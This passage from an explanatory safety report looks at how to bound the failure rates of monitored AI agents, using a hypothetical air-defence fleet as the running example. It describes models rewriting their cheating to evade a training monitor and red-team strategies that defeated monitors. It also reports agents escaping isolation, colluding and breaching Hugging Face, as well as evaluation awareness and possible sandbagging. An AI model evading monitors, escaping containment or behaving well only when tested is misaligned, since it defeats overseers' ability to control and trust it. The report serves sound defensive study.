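The method also doesn't require testers to trust the agent or to know its goals, how its parameters produce its choices, or whether its training worked. If the monitor stops nearly everything a capable attacker tries, it should also stop most of what a less capable or less persistent agent would do. A red team stronger than the real agent therefore leads testers to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

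Anthropic's tests of the monitor it uses during training show how much the strength of the red team matters. The company took records of a model cheating on tasks in ways the monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview try to make the cheating less noticeable. After one try, the monitor still rated every case severe. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 tries and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cases escaped a severe rating.

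Anthropic called the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against this monitor. That is fair for a model in a laboratory, but the second setting may be the more realistic one for the air-defence fleet, because a hostile government that stole or copied a weapon's monitor could practise against it for months.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on a working monitor. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, the current monitor caught 97% of attempts by models that reasoned at length and 94% by models that did not. If the fleet's monitor missed 3% of attempts, the agent could attempt harm in no more than about one in 30,000 actions.

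Several of the other tests are small. The upper bounds below follow from the published counts and assume that the cases are independent.

| What the monitor had to catch | Caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covert side tasks in which Mythos Preview had succeeded | 64 of 69 | About 15% |
| Attempts from an internal red-team exercise | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| Real cases of reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 | 66% |

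A monitor that catches all five attempts in a test could still miss nearly half of such attempts in general. These numbers are good enough for Anthropic's purpose, which is to notice a pattern of misbehaviour across many actions and correct it. They are about two orders of magnitude short of the 0.3% in the fleet example, which was enough for only the loosest of the three tolerances.

Most of Anthropic's monitoring also happens after the action, whereas a launch monitor has to stop a bad launch beforehand. The company describes this monitoring as a defence against threats it can recover from. A launch monitor that detected 97% of bad launches only after the missile had left would prevent none of them, so its effective miss rate would be 100%.

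Anthropic argues that a model that attacks at all will probably do so more than once, which gives the monitor more chances to catch it. Suppose a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack. Even if it sets its attack probability to maximize the chance of attacking exactly once, that chance is only about 37%. The rest of the time, it makes no attacks or at least two. This is a good argument about sabotage that builds up over weeks, but it doesn't help with an unintended strike, where the first attempt does the damage.

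OpenAI has published less. Diario TI reports that the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial records. OpenAI says that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, but it gives no detection rates. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent whose internal use the company paused after the agent took unwanted actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of those cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. Replaying known failures is a sensible way to check a fix, but it reveals little about failures that have not happened yet.

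Government figures are even scarcer. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Calculating an attempt rate would also require the number of actions in which the models could have tried an attack.

### When the red team is too weak

A red-team test may find no failures because the monitor is good or because the attackers were weak. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitor. The current monitor largely withstood the equivalent of seven and a half out of ten moderately sophisticated strategies, but it caught almost nothing against the best strategy that a person devised.

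Averaging such results would mislead. Suppose the fleet's monitor stops 999 ordinary attempts out of 1,000 and misses one excellent one. The measured miss rate is 0.1%, but an enemy who knows the excellent strategy will use it every time, and the miss rate will then be close to 100%. Testers have to report the most successful strategy they found along with the average miss rate, and even that describes only what this red team managed in the time it had.

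Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview would find and exploit the monitor's known weaknesses without a hint, but says its defences rely significantly on those weaknesses staying secret. It also says these defences would work less well if a knowledgeable person had corrupted the model's training. A rival military might well try that on a weapon, though very few people would attempt it against an AI company's internal research.

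An agent may also choose when to attack, while a red team instructed to attack does so every time. In SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview went unnoticed in about 4% of cases when it reasoned at length. When testers told it to act only if it was confident of success, it attempted only one task and went unnoticed about 35% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the increase may be a coincidence, because the same instruction lowered the success rate in another test. If the effect is real, tests that require an attack every time understate the miss rate for an agent that can wait.

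Testing for honest errors requires a different red team. Anthropic's assessment deliberately leaves these errors out, and its monitors look for signs of misconduct. An air-defence agent that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile would give sincere reasons for its launch, so a monitor trained to notice deceit might not flag it. The fleet's testers would have to include attempts caused by bad radar data and plausible misreadings, in roughly the proportions expected in service.

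### Attempts that resemble each other

Red teams rarely produce 1,000 unrelated ideas. Like the slightly altered radar scenes described earlier, 1,000 variations on ten strategies may amount to only ten tests. If the monitor passes all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. To meet the one-in-a-million tolerance, the agent would then have to attempt a catastrophic action less than once in 260,000 actions, compared with the one in 3,000 allowed when all 1,000 variations were counted as separate tests.

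On a benchmark called MonitorBench Hard, Anthropic ran the monitor three times on each of 20 records and reported that it caught 87%. Because the runs repeat the same records, they are closer to 20 independent tests than to 60.

Real attempts can also be connected. During the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other managed to communicate, and 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. An attempt rate estimated from single agents would have been badly wrong for the group. In the air-defence fleet, 100 assistants that share messages and run on the same model could go from no attempts to hundreds in an afternoon.

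### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for measuring the attempt rate. In a red-team test the model is told to attack, so knowing that it is being tested gives it no reason to hold back. It could still get caught on purpose to make a weak monitor look strong. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because its models' scores on covert tasks have changed plausibly from one generation to the next, and a model would have to know the trend to imitate it, but the company says it cannot rule it out.

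By contrast, when testers watch for spontaneous attempts, an agent that recognises the test can behave well. The Decoder reported on a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried training methods meant to reduce hidden scheming. The researchers found signs that the models knew they were being tested, which cast doubt on whether the improvement was genuine.

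Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal patterns that correspond to that awareness. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the model was not hiding much misbehaviour. However, Anthropic did not use the technique in its most realistic tests, and it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved badly only when it believed a situation was real.

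An audit can miss rare behaviour even if the model is not pretending. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave only under particular conditions. Anthropic's standard pre-release audit missed the problem, but its monitor caught the behaviour when it occurred. This is a good reason to have a monitor, and not to put much weight on an attempt rate of zero in a test.

The companies therefore rely heavily on evidence from ordinary use, where the agent has no test to recognise. Anthropic calls evidence from real internal use its main safeguard against evaluation awareness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without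 a major incident. OpenAI paused access to its long-running agent because of failures that its evaluations before deployment had not captured, which also supports relying on real use.

A weapons program can copy this only in part. In peacetime trials with the launch tools disabled, an agent might learn that its launches never have an effect. Testing the agent in weeks of real engagements would mean accepting the risk before collecting the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended a more modest step in September 2026, which was for developers to track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which they would not proceed. Armed forces could require the same measurement for every test result they use to estimate an attempt rate.

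### The 2026 incidents and gaps in coverage

A monitor can pass every red-team test and still miss a real attempt because nobody has turned it on. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not active. OpenAI later replayed the agents' behaviour with its current monitors running, and the result suggests that monitoring would have worked. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before the point at which the real agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

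Other gaps came to light over the following months. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's main monitor sampled only 0.2% of some kinds of traffic. At that rate, a record of 100 exchanges has about an 18% chance of having any checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled both a safety filter for contractors and the log that would have shown the filter was off.

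Coverage has a simple effect on the arithmetic. If 10% of the fleet's actions bypass the monitor, and it misses 0.3% of attempts among the rest, the overall miss rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.003 ≈ 10.3%

The agent may then attempt a catastrophic action at most once in about 100,000 actions. Short outages matter too. Even if a monitor misses nothing while it is on, a claimed miss rate of one in a million allows it to be offline for at most 32 seconds a year, unless the launchers stop whenever it does.

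OpenAI now checks for misses by taking a random 5% of the traffic that its first monitoring layer did not flag and sending it to the next layer. This is good practice, and with enough traffic it gives an estimate of both the attempt rate and the miss rate in real use. It would be of very little use for the air-defence fleet. With one attempt every ten days and a 1% miss rate, the monitor would miss one attempt every 1,000 days, and a 5% sample would include a missed attempt about once in 55 years.

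On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A test of detection alone would have scored this incident as a success, even though the response failed.

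OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It resumed on 1 October with tighter controls. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

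OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. Teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to break out of the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an earlier round of this work found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected the environment to the outside. OpenAI patched the software and decided to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Removing the connection was a sounder response than estimating how often a model would find a way through it.

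### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI also built a central halt system, called Control Room, that every research job must consult before a model can produce output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds, measured from the order and not from the misconduct (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a halt.

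Detecting a problem in 15 minutes and halting the agents in 35 seconds is fast for research. The July agents needed more than a day to get from their own environment into Hugging Face's systems, so that response would have left hours to spare. OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases also fits that pace, since it gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false before they should pause the activity.

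An air-defence engagement can be over before the halt takes effect. If the agent launches an interceptor at a friendly jet 30 kilometres away and an officer orders a halt at that moment, the agent may take up to 35 seconds to stop. An interceptor flying one kilometre a second would reach the jet in 30 seconds, and stopping the agent would not recall it. In a massed attack with one action a second, the agent could take another 35 actions after the order.

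Control Room blocks all requests if it breaks down, so a fault cannot leave the models running unchecked. On a ship under attack, a breakdown under the same design would switch off the ship's defences along with the agent.

The fleet's monitor would therefore have to approve each launch order before it takes effect. That removes the delay between the alarm and the halt, but the time the monitor takes to decide reduces the time left for interception. If it needs ten seconds, a missile approaching at 300 metres a second gets three kilometres closer before the interceptor launches.

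## Forecasting rare model behaviour from a small number of tests

The air-defence fleet's testers have so far only counted failures, and have found none in 10,000 actions. They could learn more by measuring how close the agent came to failing each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, used measurements of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries. They extended that trend to forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. That range covers the fleet's loosest tolerance but falls far short of its strictest.

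### The probability that a query produces a bad output

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues use "elicitation probability" to mean the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. If a query's elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a tester who runs it once will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass.

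Models commonly answer a harmful question safely in one test but harmfully if asked enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

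If the bad output is one exact piece of text, testers can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other wording of the same answer. Otherwise, testers have to sample many outputs and count the bad ones, and an output with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 samples to see once. Testers usually need this slower method for an agent that reasons before it acts, because many different chains of reasoning can end in the same launch order.

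As use grows, the riskiest queries tend to account for most of the total risk. If 999 radar scenes each have a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a bad launch and one scene has a one-in-100 chance, that one scene accounts for 99.99% of the expected failures. The more scenes the fleet processes, the more likely it is to encounter one like this. Jones and colleagues also found cases where no single query was very risky but small probabilities added up over many queries.

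### What extreme-value theory says about the tail

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families.

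Jones and colleagues assume that their data belong to the Gumbel family. For this family, once the threshold is high enough, the share of values above it falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. The logarithm of that share, plotted against the threshold, is therefore close to a straight line, which is easy to extend.

The choice of this family rests partly on an analogy with training. Researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably with more training, and searching through more queries also resembles optimisation. The choice is plausible, but its main support is how well the line fits the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods use only the small part of a sample that is relevant to the extremes, so very little of the data informs the fit.

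### The formula

A straight line drawn through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score uses natural logarithms, rises with p, and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in 10,000 gives a score of −2.2, and a probability of 50% gives 0.37.

They then fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

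log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, a is the slope of the line, which is negative, and b is its intercept. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about one in 1,000 at the highest score, two in 1,000 at the second highest, and so on. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives a and b.

Among n queries in service, the riskiest should have about the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives that score, Q(n), and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability:

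Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

### A worked example

Suppose testers give the air-defence agent 1,000 radar scenes and estimate the chance that it orders a launch at a friendly jet in each. The chance is one in 10,000 in the riskiest scene and one in a million in the tenth riskiest, and the eight scenes in between lie on the line through those two. The slope a is then about −5.68 and the intercept b about −19.5.

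| Scenes the fleet meets | Forecast chance of a bad launch order in the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 3.65 million (ten years) | 11% |

The line implies an average of about 1.3 bad launch orders per million actions across all scenes, or about five in ten years if the monitor stopped none. If the testers had run each scene once, they would have had about a 0.02% chance of seeing a failure.

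But about nine-tenths of the forecast risk comes from scenes rarer than one in 1,000, where the line is an extrapolation. Small errors in the test also grow as the line extends. If the riskiest scene had a chance of 3 in 100,000 and the line ran through that point instead, the forecast would fall from about five bad orders in ten years to about one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and on misaligned actions. For misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each were to give a specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

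To test for misaligned actions, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

They fitted a line to the top ten scores and, for comparison, a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

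| What they forecast | Error of the tail line | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the riskiest prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

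The tail line was more accurate in every comparison in the table, although the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of misalignment questions. Its errors were still large by engineering standards, since 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Larger test sets improved the forecasts. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

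The errors for the riskiest misaligned prompt are very small partly because they include easy cases, in which a tested prompt had already passed 50%. Without those cases, the error rises to 0.19. The direction of the errors is more encouraging. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the tail line underestimated the riskiest misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

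Most of the misuse results concern one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a relevant keyword anywhere in each answer. The average forecasting error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these forecasts covered query sets at most 100 times the size of the test set.

### The limits of the method, and a harder test

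Jones and colleagues say that a forecast based on ten scores depends heavily on which queries are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. They did not adapt the method to check which extreme-value distribution fits each case best, and they gave no uncertainty estimates. They assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

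The lack of uncertainty estimates is a serious problem for a weapons program. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, while this method gives only a best guess. A reviewer who sees a forecast of one in a million cannot tell whether the data also fit a rate of one in 10,000.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the errors come from. Some are noise, because a few top scores vary from sample to sample. Others occur because the method assumes a straight tail when the tail actually curves. The forecast can also be far too low if a rare kind of input occurs in deployment but not in the test set. No forecasting method can correct this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

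They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence about weapons-connected agents than about chatbots, but it makes Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts usually erred on the high side less reassuring.

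Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model itself to make its rare behaviour easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower its scores without becoming safer. A program that tried this would have to check the result with measurements not used in training.

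### How far the fleet's tolerance is from the tests

If a radar scene that always makes the agent order a bad launch appears once in a million scenes, it alone causes as many failures as the loosest tolerance allows. The forecast therefore has to cover scenes at least that rare, and much rarer ones for the stricter tolerances.

| "One in a million" per… | Rarest scenes that matter | Orders of magnitude beyond 10,000 test scenes |
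|---|---|---|
| action | 1 in a million | 2 |
| day, whole fleet | 1 in a billion | 5 |
| ten years, whole fleet | 1 in 3.65 trillion | 8.6 |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so only the top row is within the range they tested. They expect longer forecasts to work too, because a billion queries are only a little further along the logarithmic plot. That may be true for chatbots with stable traffic. But if the tail curves even slightly, the error in a straight-line forecast grows the further it extends, and nobody can check the result at 3.65 trillion scenes.

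A monitor that missed 1% of attempts would shorten the gap in each row by two orders of magnitude, provided that it caught bad orders as reliably in these rare scenes as in the rest. Testing on ten million simulated scenes would shorten each gap by three orders of magnitude. Either measure alone would still leave the strictest tolerance out of range. Using both would leave it 3.6 orders of magnitude beyond the tests, just past the range that Jones and colleagues checked, and the answer would depend on how realistic the simulator was.

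Even the forecast in the top row needs a wide margin. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the chance of any bad output were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. If an agent's forecast rate is one in a million, its true rate could easily be one in 50,000, which would mean 73 attempts in ten years.

### When an enemy searches for the worst input

The forecast treats the scenes encountered in service as random draws, but an enemy chooses them. In the worked example, the riskiest of 3.65 million scenes had an 11% chance of causing a bad launch order. The fleet would meet that scene by chance about once in ten years. An enemy who discovered it and staged it ten times would have about a 70% chance of causing at least one bad launch order.

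A deliberate search can also find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Even rewordings that aren't meant to defeat the safeguards can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 such rewordings for each harmful question. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

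Testers could sample from an enemy's search instead of from ordinary traffic. A red team could run 1,000 independent searches, each with the same computing budget, and record the highest elicitation probability found in each. A line fitted to the top ten values would then forecast what an enemy with 100,000 such searches might find. Jones and colleagues' misuse experiment was a simple version of this, in which a model wrote the queries as attacks but did not adapt them to the target's answers.

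This forecast holds only for enemies who search the same way as the red team. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from other families, the squared forecast error rose more than fourfold. A military could collect samples of past enemy tactics, but the next method of attack may not be among them.

Another reply, from Jones and colleagues, is to forecast continuously during use. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to failing, and the trend can indicate how much longer it can run at low risk. The fleet's engineers could replay each day's 1,000 scenes on a copy of the agent not connected to launchers and refit the line. If an enemy was probing the defences, the scores might rise before a disaster, but they would give no such warning of an enemy who had rehearsed on a stolen copy of the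 agent.

### Importance sampling and rare-event simulation

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for each scene, which is slow to measure by plain sampling. Importance sampling is faster. It draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a particular bad launch order 10% of the time and the original gives it once in a million. Each such order then counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure, and the weighted average is one in a million.

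Angell and colleagues made the altered model by taking the original model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and adding a vector that encourages harmful answers. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also combined these estimates with extreme-value theory to predict the worst risk in a larger set of new queries. The predictions were reliable, but the new set was only a little over twice as large as the test set.

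In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to fail, which let them estimate much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In one set of tests, on events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in at least 95% of runs. Training the altered model took another 38,400 samples for each event. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million samples for the same accuracy.

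These results come from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most of the "failures" were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, which the researchers chose because they could calculate the right answer separately. That isn't possible for a bad launch. Also, if the altered model rarely takes one of the paths to failure, the samples may never include it, and the estimate can look stable while being far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe cannot guarantee that the samples cover unseen paths.

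Another approach breaks a rare failure into more frequent steps. If testers can define six stages leading to a bad launch, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage gets through it, the chance of getting through all six is one in a million. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a moderate number of runs by starting new runs from where the most advanced ones got to. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, sampling more continuations of partly written outputs that look informative, without training an altered model.

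In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead bias sampling towards outputs with unusual scores. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

AI companies also have versions of their models with less safety training, which fail more often. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend such a version with the finished model, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolate the trend to the finished model. This method is easy to apply if the company will share the less safe version. But it is another extrapolation, so a program could not treat it as an independent check on the tail line without first comparing the two methods' errors.

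### Estimates from inside the model

Other research tries to calculate rare probabilities from how the network works. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for small language models that always choose their most likely next word. The task was to estimate how often a particular rare word would come out when the inputs were random.

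They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the word, with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. If the search never finds such an input, the estimated probability is zero. One of the activation methods avoids this problem by splitting each observed set of activations into two parts and recombining the parts, which turns 1,000 observations into a million artificial ones. This method treats the parts as independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

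Parulekar and Liu used the step-by-step approach on the activations instead, to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method often did better than the older one when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A weapons program would probably prefer that bias, though overestimates also do harm if they keep a useful defence out of service. All of these models had one to four layers.

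The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since moved to even simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes calculations that clearly beat random sampling on wide, untrained networks with random parameters. Such calculations might eventually reveal how a failure could happen even if no test had triggered it, but the center says it is a long way from applying the idea to training frontier models.

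### Trials on agents and monitors

Few of these methods have been applied to agents. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the misaligned actions were answers to multiple-choice questions. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the tail line to an agent that must avoid traps as it moves through a small grid, and they believe this was its first use outside language models. Angell and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn conversations to future work.

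OpenAI has tested models in conditions closer to those agents face in real use, by replaying past traffic rather than extrapolating. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The model also suspected it was being tested much less often in the replays than in traditional evaluations.

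The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay did not match the real environment. With a perfect match, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Tools cause much of the mismatch because their results depend on outside conditions that the replay has to imitate. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulated tools, including for OpenAI's internal agents. An air-defence replay would have to imitate radars, other assistants and an enemy who reacts to each launch.

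The closest work for monitors is *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes the UK AI Security Institute. *SCARCE* applied the step-by-step approach to the activations of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. It estimated how often a chatbot would give unsafe answers if a chosen share of its users were attackers. The estimates were within 3% of reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The error rose to about 42% when the researchers switched to a different style of attack without recalibrating.

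Answers counted as unsafe only if Llama Guard flagged them, so any unsafe answer it missed counted as safe. This result therefore doesn't measure how often Llama Guard misses unsafe answers. To estimate a monitor's miss rate, testers need an independent record of the truth, such as a simulator's record of which aircraft are friendly.

With such a simulator, the fleet's testers could apply Jones and colleagues' method to the agent and monitor together. They would define a failure as the agent ordering a launch at a friendly jet and the monitor approving it, then estimate the probability of failure in each scene. The scenes with the highest estimates would include ones that mislead both models, so the testers would not have to assume that the two fail independently. None of the experiments described here measured that joint probability.

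## AI-flown fighter aircraft and the safety programs that limit them

If engineers cannot measure how often an agent and its monitor fail together, they can instead give the monitor a job simple enough to verify. Aircraft designers do this with runtime assurance, in which a small, verified program monitors a complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to cross a limit. US Air Force F-16s have carried such a program since 2014 to keep them from hitting the ground. The Air Force has also flown AI agents in mock dogfights, so its test aircraft are the closest working example of an untrusted AI under a trusted monitor.

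### How runtime assurance works

The main controller can be a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a monitor and a backup controller surround it. In one common version, the program repeats these steps at short intervals:

1. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and the command that the main controller wants to give.
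2. It predicts where the aircraft would go if it obeyed that command for a moment and the backup then took over.
3. If the whole predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state where the aircraft can safely remain, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes control immediately, while its manoeuvre can still work.
5. Once the danger has passed, the main controller gets control back.

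The prediction is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits and already doomed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If a car can slow down at a rate a, the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is

v = √(2ad)

If a vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the fastest it can go and still stop within 50 metres is about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the monitor has to brake when the wall is 50 metres away.

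The guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when someone replaces the controller. This would help the air-defence fleet, where a new model arrives every month and most of the evidence about the old one no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee holds for a mathematical model of the vehicle, which never matches the real vehicle exactly, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use runtime assurance.

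### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

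The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory says that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths.

That result is excellent for pilots, because they very rarely fly into the ground, but it is far from a near-zero miss rate. If the air-defence agent attempted a catastrophic action every ten days and its monitor missed 2% of these attempts, about seven would get through in ten years.

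The designers deliberately accepted that Auto GCAS would fail to prevent some collisions. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and also when the jet is too slow to complete the manoeuvre or a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

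To avoid false alarms, engineers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A launch monitor would also need to avoid false alarms, because officers who lost a real interception to one might bypass the monitor.

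### The X-62A trials

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, loaded AI agents into it and let them fly it, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five simulated dogfights, but The Washington Times (2024) reports that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

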